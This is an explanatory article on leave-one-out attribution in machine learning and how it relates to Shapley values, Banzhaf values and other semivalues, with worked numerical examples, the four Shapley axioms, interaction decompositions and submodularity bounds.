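# Leave-one-out attribution and how it compares with Shapley values

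## What does removing one input measure?

Leave-one-out attribution estimates how much each input to a machine-learning model mattered to the model's output. An analyst removes one input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The analyst then puts that input back and repeats the process with the next one until every input has a score.

Attribution is the task of scoring the things that may have produced an output. An applicant whose loan was turned down by a bank's model may want to know whether income or postcode weighed more heavily, and someone reading a language model's answer to a question may want to know which of the documents it was given the answer depended on. Leave-one-out is about the simplest way to find out. Its best-known alternative, the Shapley value, comes from game theory and averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others.

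### The score, with a worked example

An input is whatever unit the analyst removes, such as a feature (a patient's age, for example), a word, a sentence, a document or a training example. N is the set of all inputs. For any subset S of N, the value function v(S) is a single number, the measured output when only the inputs in S are present. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) bring 26 explanation methods under one framework and point out that v can be almost anything, including a probability, an error or the activity of a hidden layer in a neural network. The analyst also has to choose a removal rule, which sets what replaces a removed input (nothing, a blank or a typical value, for example). This choice affects the numbers.

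The leave-one-out score (LOO) of input i is then

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive score means the output was higher with the input than without it. An input's marginal contribution to a set of other inputs is the change in v when it is added to that set, so the LOO score of input i is its marginal contribution to the set of all the other inputs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A prompt holds three sentences about a museum, followed by the question of when it closes on Friday:

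- A: The museum closes at six.
- B: On Fridays it stays open three hours longer.
- C: The last guided tour on Friday starts at five.

The model outputs "At nine". The analyst keeps that answer fixed and computes its probability under each shortened prompt. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Analysts usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

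| Sentences in the prompt | Log-probability of "At nine" | Probability | LOO of the missing sentence (log-probability) | LOO of the missing sentence (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −1 | 0.37 | | |
| B and C | −4 | 0.02 | A: 3 | A: 0.35 |
| A and C | −6 | 0.002 | B: 5 | B: 0.37 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 0.61 | C: −0.5 | C: −0.24 |

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) set out in *AttriBoT* to compute the log-probability version efficiently for large language models. On that scale, sentence B matters much more than A, since removing B makes the answer about 150 times less probable, while removing A makes it about 20 times less probable. On the plain probability scale, the two scores are nearly equal, because a probability that has already fallen to 2 percent can't fall much further. Both columns are correct, but they use different value functions, so a LOO score means little unless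 the reader knows which v was used.

Sentence C has a negative score because the model does better without it. Its mention of five o'clock shifts some probability towards a wrong answer.

The model never writes a new answer in this procedure. Without sentence B it might have replied "At six", but the score records only that "At nine" became improbable. A high score also doesn't mean that a sentence supports the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the passages that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support it. LOO is contributive. If the model had misread sentence B and answered "At three", a search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but B could still score high, which would help someone trace the error.

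### Features, passages and training examples

The same subtraction works for different kinds of input. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that research on input features, training data and the internal parts of models developed in separate communities with their own vocabularies, although the techniques were largely shared. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers part of a picture with a grey square and measures how the prediction changes. Its counterpart for training data is leave-one-out retraining.

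For a feature of one prediction, v is typically the probability of the predicted class. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, takes the outcome the model predicts on the complete input and scores each feature by how much the probability of that outcome drops when the feature is removed. For text, the inputs may be sentences or whole documents, as in the museum example, or steps in a longer record. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes earlier components from the record of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, to see which made a later piece of behaviour likely. There v is the average log-probability per token, so a long piece of behaviour does not get larger scores merely because of its length.

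When the inputs are training examples, v(S) is the output, on a fixed test case, of a model trained only on the examples in S. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would have changed if a given training point had been absent. Answering this directly means training a new model for every point, which they call "prohibitively slow", so they estimate the effect from the parameters of the model already trained.

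A second difficulty with retraining is that two runs on identical data can produce different models. The difference between v(N) and v(N without i) therefore reflects both the effect of the example and random variation between runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines an expected LOO score, the average effect over many runs, and notes that a stable estimate may require an extremely large number of them. The basic LOO formula is the same for a sentence in a prompt, whose score can simply be measured, but a training example's score has to be estimated statistically.

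### One prediction or a whole dataset

All the scores so far are local, meaning that they concern one output. A global score concerns the model's behaviour over a dataset, usually its accuracy. The formula is the same, but v is different. For example, v(S) might be the negative of the average error over all cases, so that a better model has a higher value. LOO is then how much the average error rises when the analyst removes a feature from every case. If the analyst also refits the model without the feature, the result is LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out, where "covariate" means a feature), a standard tool for tabular data.

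*ModelLens* (2026), a paper on choosing a suitable model for a given task, uses LOO to score kinds of information about the candidate models and the datasets, such as a model's name or its written description. Each score is the drop in performance when that kind of information is removed from the full system. The paper describes this as a contribution "under a fixed context". The phrase fits LOO generally, since each input is always scored with all the others present.

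An input can have a low global score even if it matters a lot in a few cases. Covert and colleagues show that the dataset-wide value function is the average of the value functions for single cases, when both measure error. A global LOO score is therefore the average of the local ones. Suppose a hospital model has a field for a certain allergy, which reduces the error by 2 units for one patient in a thousand and does nothing for the rest. The field's global score is 0.002, but dropping the field because of that score would be a serious mistake for that one patient.

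### Deleted cases, ignored features, erased words

Statisticians were removing things one at a time long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to know how far each data point determined the fitted coefficients of a regression, and proposed to compute them again with that point deleted and measure how far they moved. This looks as if it would take n + 1 regressions for n data points. Cook showed that some algebra reduces them to one, because the distance for point i equals

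D(i) = (t² / p) × (variance of the predicted value / variance of the residual)

where p is the number of coefficients and t is the studentized residual, meaning the gap between the observed and fitted values divided by its standard error. Every term comes from the regression on the full data. Unlike a LOO score, D has no sign, since it measures how far a whole set of coefficients moves and not whether some single output rises or falls.

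Cook's main example uses figures on American employment and six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year that fits the regression worst, by studentized residual, is 1956. But the year whose deletion moves the coefficients most is 1951, with a D of 0.61 against 0.23 for 1956. Being unusual and being influential are different properties, and only deletion, or algebra equivalent to it, measures the second. (Cook remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.)

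The idea was being used to explain individual predictions by 2008, when Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a method that works with any classifier. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) describe a feature's contribution under this method as the model's prediction minus the average prediction when that feature takes other values, and they call the approach "myopic". For example, the value of "1 OR 1" is still 1 if either digit is hidden, so each digit gets a score of zero. That seems wrong, since the answer came from those digits.

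Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought removal to language processing. Besides removing words, they set to zero single dimensions of word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network) and single hidden units. Their importance score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over examples. In a network that judged the sentiment of film reviews, the top word was "masterpiece", with a score of 104. Dividing by the original log-likelihood inflates the score wherever the model was nearly certain to begin with. On a single review, a fall in the probability of the correct label from 99 to 35 percent would produce a score that high.

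A word gets a negative score when the network judges a review more accurately without it. One unfavourable review called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", and "revelatory" scored negative. Li and colleagues used such cases to diagnose errors, and found that praise inside a concession was one pattern that misled the network.

### Removal as counterfactual reasoning

Many researchers, often working independently, have chosen to explain models by removing inputs. Covert and colleagues suggest that this is because people already explain events this way. Psychologists classify counterfactual thoughts by how they change the past, and *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* gives examples. A student who failed an exam may imagine having gone to the review session (additive) or having studied instead of playing video games (substitutive). Travellers who missed a train may imagine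 not having stopped for a drink (subtractive). Covert and colleagues view removal-based explanation as subtractive counterfactual reasoning applied to a model.

Leave-one-out attribution has also been identified with the method of difference, one of John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes. According to the textbook chapter *Mill's Methods of Discovery*, if a phenomenon occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases are alike in every circumstance except one, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Historians and doctors seldom get such a pair of cases, but an analyst with a computer model can make one at will by removing one input and keeping everything else the same.

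The causes here are causes of the model's output, which Covert and colleagues distinguish from causes in the world. If a loan model relies on postcode, LOO may well reveal it, but rerunning the model can't show whether living in a certain postcode leads anyone to default. The word "subtractive" is also slightly inaccurate for some of the methods. Putting a grey square over part of a photograph replaces one picture with another, which is closer to the example of the student and the video games.

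Still, the LOO score takes little compute by the standards of the field, because n inputs need only n + 1 evaluations, one with everything present and one for each removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a context of 98 sentences, for which LOO would take 99 runs of the model, whereas those sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets. The score is also deterministic if the model, the output and the removal rule are fixed and the rule involves no random sampling, so two analysts who score the museum prompt under those conditions will get the same three numbers.

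The best thing about LOO, however, is that it measures the change in v from something a person could do, such as deleting a sentence from a prompt or no longer collecting a feature. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test attribution methods by removing the sources with the highest scores and measuring how far the log-probability of the response drops. When the test removes a single source, no method can beat LOO, because the drop is that source's LOO score.

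### Redundancy and complementarity

The guarantee covers removing one input while the others stay in place, and inputs often depend on one another. Redundancy means that two or more inputs can produce the same effect, so removing any one of them changes little. For example, if two flatmates at home together each have a key to the front door, losing one key locks nobody out. Complementarity means that inputs produce an effect together that none produces alone, as with a bank deposit box that opens only when both the customer's key and the bank's key are in the lock. LOO gives each front-door key a score of zero and each deposit-box key full credit for opening the box. Sentences A and B in the museum prompt are complementary because getting nine requires both the six and the three.

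Redundancy is often hard to spot in practice. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* describes two clinical flags, either of which is enough to send a patient for immediate treatment. In *ModelLens*, the overlapping inputs are a model's name and its description. Each helps considerably by itself but adds less when the other is present. Li and colleagues found a stranger case in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. One of its 50 dimensions, the 31st, dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the network, the 26th dimension became dominant instead. Both dimensions tracked how common a word is. Performance did not drop after they removed both and retrained the network again.

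## Why were Shapley values brought in, and how do they contain leave-one-out?

Štrumbelj and Kononenko looked beyond removing one input at a time because that method can miss redundant inputs. For example, it gives both digits of "1 OR 1" a score of zero. In earlier work, they had proposed examining every subset of the inputs, including the case where both digits are missing. Their 2010 paper showed that the scores they derived from these subsets were Shapley values, which game theorists had been using since 1953.

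The calculation for "1 OR 1" is short. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's removal rule replaces a hidden digit with each value it could take, 0 or 1, and v(S) is the average result. With both digits hidden there are four equally likely expressions, and three of them equal 1, so v is 3/4. With either digit visible the result is certain, so v is 1, and it is still 1 with both visible. The LOO score of the first digit is therefore

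v(both) − v(second digit only) = 1 − 1 = 0

and the second digit's score is also 0.

Now suppose the digits appear one at a time. Whichever comes first raises v from 3/4 to 1, a marginal contribution of 1/4, and the other then adds nothing. The Shapley value of a digit is its average marginal contribution over the two possible orders, (1/4 + 0)/2 = 1/8. The two values sum to 1/4, the full rise from 3/4 to 1.

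### Orderings and subsets

In a cooperative game, v(S) is what a group S of players can earn together, such as the profit a firm would make with only some of its employees. A player may be worth a lot to one group and nothing to another, but the mathematician Lloyd Shapley wanted a single number for each player. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this number as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

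For a model, the players are the inputs. There are n! ways to order n inputs, and the Shapley value is the average over all of them:

Shapley(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orderings, of v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)

In the museum example, the three inputs are the closing time (A), the Friday extension (B) and the guided tour (C). LOO needed only four values of v, the log-probability of "At nine", but the Shapley value needs all eight, including v(∅), the value with no sentences. The four new numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

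| Sentences present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | −7 | −6 | −4 | −6.5 | −0.5 | −6 | −4 | −1 |

Each row of the next table starts from an empty prompt and adds the sentences in the order shown.

| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
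| B, A, C | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 6 because every ordering starts at −7 and ends at −1. Sentence C has a Shapley value of zero even though it affects the output. It helps a little on its own, perhaps because it at least tells the model that the museum is open on Friday afternoon, and it hurts a little when A and B are both already present.

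Many orderings give the same marginal contribution, since it depends only on which inputs come before i and not on their order. If S is the set of inputs before i and has s members, those members can come in s! orders and the inputs after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. Grouping the orderings by S gives the second standard formula:

Shapley(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

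The weight in the first bracket equals 1/n divided by the number of sets of that size. *Seeing Through Distractions*, a 2026 paper on attribution, describes the equivalent sampling procedure. The procedure picks a size from 0 to n − 1, with each size equally likely, then picks a set of that size at random and measures what i adds to it. The Shapley value is the expected result.

LOO is one of the terms in this sum. The only set of size n − 1 that leaves out i is the set of all the other inputs, so it has the full weight of 1/n. The marginal contribution of i to that set is its LOO score. In terms of orderings, LOO is what an input contributes when it comes last. Sentence A comes last in two of the six rows above and contributes 3 in both, which is its LOO score.

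The LOO term has the largest weight in the Shapley average, tied only with the term for the empty set. With eight inputs, its weight is 1/8, while each of the 35 sets of size three has a weight of 1/280. But the LOO term's weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In a context of 98 sentences it is about 1 percent, and the other 99 percent of the weight goes to contexts in which at least one other sentence is missing. There are far too many of those to evaluate, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the average from a random sample of orderings.

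### The four axioms

An average over orderings is only one of many possible ways to summarise all those marginal contributions. Shapley's argument for it was axiomatic. He set out conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a list of four:

- Efficiency. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none. In symbols, the sum of score(i) over all i in N equals v(N) − v(∅).
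- Symmetry. Two inputs that contribute the same to every set of other inputs get the same score. If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S that contains neither, then score(i) = score(j).
- Dummy. An input that never changes the output gets zero. If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then score(i) = 0.
- Additivity. If the output is the sum of two quantities, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two. For value functions v and w, score(i) for v + w equals score(i) for v plus score(i) for w.

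(Shapley's own list had only three. In the version that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives, his efficiency axiom also takes care of the dummies.)

LOO satisfies symmetry. If i and j contribute equally to every set that contains neither, they contribute equally to the set of all inputs except i and j. Then v(N without j) = v(N without i), and subtracting each from v(N) gives equal scores. LOO also satisfies the dummy axiom because an input that changes nothing in any set changes nothing when all the others are present. It satisfies additivity because LOO is a subtraction, and the difference between two sums is the sum of the differences.

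Of these properties, LOO lacks only efficiency, because its scores don't always add up to the total change. In "1 OR 1" they add up to 0, but the total is a rise of 1/4. In the museum prompt they add up to 3 + 5 − 0.5 = 7.5, but the total is 6. Covert and colleagues reach the same conclusion about LOO, and they point out that efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from the simpler rules that share its other properties.

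The dummy axiom requires any input without an effect to score zero, but under the axioms an input can also score zero and still have an effect. The digits in "1 OR 1" do so under LOO, and sentence C does so under the Shapley value.

How much is efficiency worth? Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that it puts the scores on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare between cases and between models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used method SHAP, call the property local accuracy. In their version, the explanation starts from a base value, the average prediction, and the scores then lead to the actual prediction with nothing left over. They prove that any other method that explains a prediction as a sum of scores must violate either local accuracy or a second property, consistency. Consistency means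 that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every set, its score must not fall. LOO passes that test, since the LOO score is itself one of those contributions. So Lundberg and Lee's theorem counts against LOO only for a reader who wants the scores to add up. (Critics also doubt whether these axioms suit the explanation of models at all, especially when features correlate.)

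### How each score divides an interaction

The failure to add up has an exact size, which comes from breaking the output into interactions. The interaction I(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the inputs in T are present. By definition,

v(S) − v(∅) = the sum of I(T) over all non-empty sets T inside S

which fixes every I(T), starting with the smallest sets. For a single input, I is what it adds to nothing, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair,

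I({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

and for larger sets the pattern continues with alternating signs:

I(T) = the sum, over all sets R inside T, of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R)

where |T| is the number of inputs in T. A positive interaction between two inputs indicates complementarity and a negative one redundancy. In the museum prompt, A, B and C have individual effects of 1, 3 and 0.5. A and B together add another 2.5. The pairs A, C and B, C each have an interaction of −0.5, and the interaction of all three sentences happens to be 0.

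Both scores follow directly. The value v(N) includes the interactions of all sets, and v(N without i) includes those of the sets that don't contain i. Subtracting one from the other leaves the sets that do:

LOO(i) = the sum of I(T) over all T that contain i

For the Shapley value, imagine the inputs arriving in a random order. The interaction I(T) enters the output at the moment when the last member of T arrives, and that member gets all of it. Since each member of T is equally likely to be last, each receives an equal share on average:

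Shapley(i) = the sum of I(T)/|T| over all T that contain i

Therefore

LOO(i) − Shapley(i) = the sum of (1 − 1/|T|) × I(T) over all T that contain i

The factor is zero when T has one member, so an input's individual effect cancels out. The factor is 1/2 for pairs and 2/3 for triples, and it approaches 1 as T grows. Sentence A has a LOO score of 1 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 3 and a Shapley value of 1 + 1.25 − 0.25 = 2. The difference of 1 is half of 2.5 plus half of −0.5.

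Štrumbelj and Kononenko arrived at the Shapley value by dividing each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For "1 OR 1", they found that each digit had an effect of 1/4 and the pair had an interaction of −1/4. Each digit gets half of the interaction, so its Shapley value is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Leave-one-out assigns the whole −1/4 to each digit, so each scores 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

The total of the LOO scores follows too. Each I(T) appears once in the score of every member of T, so it appears |T| times in the total, when it should appear once:

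sum of all LOO scores − [v(N) − v(∅)] = the sum of (|T| − 1) × I(T) over all non-empty T

For the museum prompt this is 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, the gap between 7.5 and 6. LOO scores sum to more than the total when complementarity outweighs redundancy, and to less when redundancy is greater. They can also sum to the total by coincidence, if the two cancel out.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding results for neural networks, including that Shapley values split each interaction equally among its members and that occlusion gives each member the full amount. In their toy example, a network recognises study rooms. A book in the picture adds 3 to the output, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2. The book's LOO score is 3 + 2 = 5, and its Shapley value is 3 + 2/3. They object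 that occlusion "repeatedly allocates" the same interaction to each of its members, because they think a faithful method should allocate each interaction exactly once.

That requirement is the efficiency axiom applied to one interaction at a time, so it is hardly independent evidence for the Shapley value. If someone covers the book, the output does fall by 5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend the equal split by arguing that the interaction would not exist if any one of its members were missing. That is a good reason to treat the members alike, but it supports LOO's scores equally well, since removing any one member removes the whole interaction. Dividing by |T| is necessary only if the scores have to add up.

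The identity also corrects a common complaint about LOO. Covert and colleagues write that measuring a single marginal contribution ignores interactions, and Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, say much the same about LOO for training data. In fact, every interaction that involves an input enters its LOO score, and enters it in full. What LOO can't do is tell them apart, since it reports only their sum, and a large effect and a large redundancy can cancel. (The Shapley value is also a single sum, so sentence C's helpful and harmful effects can cancel there.)

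Interactions also help explain why the four axioms leave only one rule. By additivity, an analyst can treat v as a sum of simple games, one for each set T, in which the output is I(T) if all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Inputs outside T are dummies in that game and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. Efficiency requires those amounts to add up to I(T), so each member gets I(T)/|T|. LOO satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency, because it gives each member the full I(T).

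### Semivalues

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out which rules remain when the efficiency axiom is dropped, and called them semivalues. Their conditions are slightly stricter than the three remaining axioms. Those axioms alone would also allow, for example, a rule that doubled every LOO score. Under their conditions, an input that adds the same fixed amount to every set must score exactly that amount, and no input can have a negative score if adding inputs never lowers the output.

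For a fixed number of inputs n, every semivalue is a weighted average of input i's average marginal contributions to sets of each size from 0 to n − 1. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. LOO puts all the weight on size n − 1, while the add-one-first score, v({i}) − v(∅), puts all of it on size 0. The Shapley value weights every size equally.

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, instead weights every set equally. Most sets are of medium size, so they get most of the weight. *Dimensions of Power*, a 2026 guide to such measures, compares the two values for eight players. Sets of three or four other players get 25 percent of the weight in the Shapley value and about 55 percent in the Banzhaf value. The set of all seven others, the one LOO uses, gets 12.5 percent in the Shapley value and less than 1 percent in the Banzhaf value.

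Suppose that each of the other inputs is present with probability p, independently of the rest, and consider what i adds on average. Its contribution includes I(T) only if the other |T| − 1 members of T are all present, which happens with probability p^(|T| − 1). Setting p to 1 gives LOO, setting it to 0 gives the add-one-first score, and setting it to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. Drawing p uniformly from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, because the average of p^(|T| − 1) is then 1/|T|. Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue that works for any number of inputs comes from some probability distribution over p, and that only the uniform distribution gives a value that satisfies efficiency.

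Here are all four scores for the study room, where the output with everything present is 5.

| Score | Chance that each other input is present | Share of I(T) for each member of T | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-first | 0 | all if T has one member, otherwise none | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2^(\|T\| − 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Shapley | uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/\|T\| | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
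| LOO | 1 | all | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The Shapley value is thus a compromise between scoring an input alone and scoring it with all the other inputs present. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call the add-one-first score a feature's pure effect, the Shapley value its partial effect and LOO its full effect. They computed all three for a language model that judged the sentiment of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect when it was the only word present. Its Shapley value and LOO score were both positive, because in the full sentence it helps shift the judgement from the acting to the movie.

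There are good reasons not to insist on efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total. Dubey and colleagues considered it natural for dividing something fairly, but they were interested in values that describe a player's prospects in a game, where nothing has to be divided. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, report a similar argument from research on training data. Someone looking for bad examples needs only a ranking, and multiplying every Shapley value by ten would destroy efficiency without changing the ranking. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, a 2026 paper, adds that in earlier experiments other semivalues often did better than the Shapley value in practical tasks. These arguments don't settle which semivalue to use instead, and the choice matters because different semivalues can produce different rankings.

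## When do the two scores agree, and when do they differ in size, rank or sign?

The gap between an input's LOO score and its Shapley value comes entirely from the interactions that involve the input. The five small games below show how much this gap can vary. None of them has interactions among more than two inputs, and all have v(∅) = 0, so an input's add-one-first score equals its value on its own.

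| Game | Each input alone | All together | Interaction | LOO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| AND | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| XOR at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Two copies and a third input | 1, 1, 0.3 | 1.3 | −1, between the copies | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Two heaters | 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

An input's leave-one-out score is its value alone plus its interaction, and its Shapley score is its value alone plus half of that interaction.

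### Differences in size

The two scores agree when the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate amounts, one for each input present. An input then adds the same amount to any set it joins, so its LOO score, its Shapley value and every other semivalue equal that amount. Linear regression is the standard example, if a fixed baseline value replaces each removed feature.

Few models are exactly additive, but LOO and Shapley scores stay close when a model is nearly additive. Tian and colleagues consider a function v that is additive except for an error of at most ξ in each value. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v, so it lies within 2ξ of the amount the input adds in the additive part. The LOO score is one marginal contribution and the Shapley value is an average of them, so both lie within 2ξ of that amount and differ by at most 4ξ.

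AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are present, like a deposit box that needs two keys. The whole output comes from the interaction between the inputs, and each LOO score includes all of it, so the two scores add up to 2. The overcount grows with the number of inputs. If a box needed ten keys, each key would have a LOO score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/10.

### Differences in sign

XOR, or "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. A staircase light with two switches works the same way, since flipping either switch turns it on and flipping both leaves it off. When both digits are 1 and removing a digit sets it to 0, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Each LOO score is 1 − 2 = −1, because removing either digit raises the output from 0 to 1. Each Shapley value includes only half the interaction, so it is 1 − 1 = 0. Symmetry and efficiency require this value, because the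 digits are interchangeable and the output is 0 whether both are present or both are removed.

In the heater game the two scores have opposite signs. Either heater alone makes a small room comfortable, which counts as 1, but both together make it too hot, which counts as 0.5. No heating counts as 0. When both heaters are on, switching one off raises comfort by 0.5, so each has a LOO score of −0.5. But two heaters are still better than none, and the Shapley value divides that benefit of 0.5 equally, giving each heater 0.25. The scores don't contradict each other, but someone deciding whether to switch a heater off needs the LOO score, because they could take the positive Shapley value as a reason to leave both on.

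Suppose a game has only pair interactions, and an input is worth a alone, with a positive, and has pair interactions that add up to −r. Its LOO score is a − r and its Shapley value is a − r/2, so LOO is negative and Shapley is positive when r is between a and 2a. In the heater game, a is 1 and r is 1.5, so the signs differ. In XOR, r is exactly 2a, so the Shapley value is zero.

The LOO score can also be positive when the Shapley value is negative. For example, if an input lowers the output by 1 on its own but has a positive interaction of 1.5 with another input, its LOO score is 0.5 and its Shapley value is −0.25.

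### Differences in rank

In the fourth game, A and B are copies of the same document, and either is enough to raise the output by 1. Document C adds 0.3 whatever else is present. Removing only one copy doesn't change the output, so LOO ranks C first, whereas Shapley ranks it last.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how many documents will be kept. If only one is kept, the Shapley ranking is better because its top document is a copy, worth 1, while the top document in the LOO ranking is C, worth 0.3. If two are kept, the LOO ranking is better because its top two are C and one of the copies, worth 1.3 together, while the top two in the Shapley ranking are both copies, worth 1 together.

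*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two models with identical responses each get positive Shapley credit, even though each makes the other fully redundant. The paper concludes that the Shapley value can't detect redundancy. Two unrelated documents worth 0.5 each would get the same Shapley values as the copies A and B, but their LOO scores would be 0.5 instead of 0.

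A rank reversal needs at least three inputs. With only two, LOO and Shapley differ by half of the interaction between the inputs. This difference is the same for both inputs, so it can't change their order. More generally, an interaction that involves both i and j adds the same amount to i's score as to j's under either method. Their order can change only because of interactions that involve one of them and not the other, such as the redundancy between A and B, which doesn't involve C.

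### When contributions only fall or only rise

For some value functions, it's possible to say in advance which score will be larger. A function v is submodular if an input's marginal contribution never rises as the set of other inputs grows. Economists would call this diminishing returns. It is supermodular if the marginal contribution never falls. (Game theorists call such a game convex.)

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a paper on choosing teams of AI agents, proves that in the submodular case

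LOO(i) ≤ Shapley(i) ≤ add-one-first(i)

To prove this, we add the inputs one at a time in any order. When i is added, the set already present lies between the empty set and the set of all other inputs. By submodularity, i contributes at most what it adds to the empty set (its add-one-first score) and at least what it adds to all the other inputs (its LOO score). These bounds hold for every ordering, so they also hold for the average over orderings, which is the Shapley value. In the supermodular case, both inequalities reverse by the same argument, so LOO is at least the Shapley value.

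A function of two inputs has only one interaction, and the sign of that interaction determines which score is larger. LOO is smaller than the Shapley value when the interaction is negative, as in XOR and the heater game, and larger when it is positive, as in AND.

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, use a submodular example with eight inputs:

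f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

where each x is 1 if the input is present and 0 if not. Input 8 is worth 7 alone but only 1 when it comes last, because inputs 5, 6 and 7 can nearly replace it. Its Shapley value is 2.5. Input 4 is worth 4 alone, 3 when it comes last, and 3.25 on average. Chang and colleagues find it counterintuitive that input 4 gets more Shapley credit than input 8, and they propose a score that discards negative interactions, which gives 4 to input 4 and 7 to input 8. By their standard LOO is worse still, since it scores input 4 three times as high as input 8.

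*Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) suggests a way to see how far LOO can fall below the Shapley value when v is submodular. In that case, an input's average contribution to random sets of size j never rises as j goes from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value is the mean of these n averages, and LOO is the last of them. The gap between the two is limited by the curvature, c, which is 1 minus the smallest ratio of any input's LOO score to its add-one-first score. If adding an input never lowers the output and every input has a positive add-one-first score, LOO(i) is at least (1 − c) times Shapley(i). With a curvature of 0.2, for example, no input's LOO score is more than 20 percent below its Shapley value.

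Low curvature also limits how much value is lost by using the wrong ranking. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) proves that picking the inputs with the highest LOO, Shapley or Banzhaf scores achieves at least (1 − c)² of the best possible value for a set of that size, where c is the curvature. At a curvature of 0.2, that is 64 percent. Exact copies give a curvature of 1, so the guarantee falls to zero in the game with documents A and B, where the rankings differ.

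Supermodular functions are common in studies of computer simulations. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, let v(S) be the share of the variance in a simulation's output that the inputs in S explain. If the inputs are statistically independent, each interaction is a share of the variance, so it can't be negative. An input's LOO score, which engineers call its total Sobol' index, is then an upper bound on its Shapley value, and its add-one-first score, the first-order Sobol' index, is a lower bound. Iooss and Prieur show that these bounds can fail when the inputs depend on one another.

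XOR gets different scores when v is the share of the variance explained. If two fair coin tosses determine the digits, neither digit alone explains any of the variance in the result, but together they explain all of it. LOO is therefore 1 for each digit and Shapley is 0.5, as for AND. The scores of −1 and 0 in the table came from a different v, the output for one particular pair of digits.

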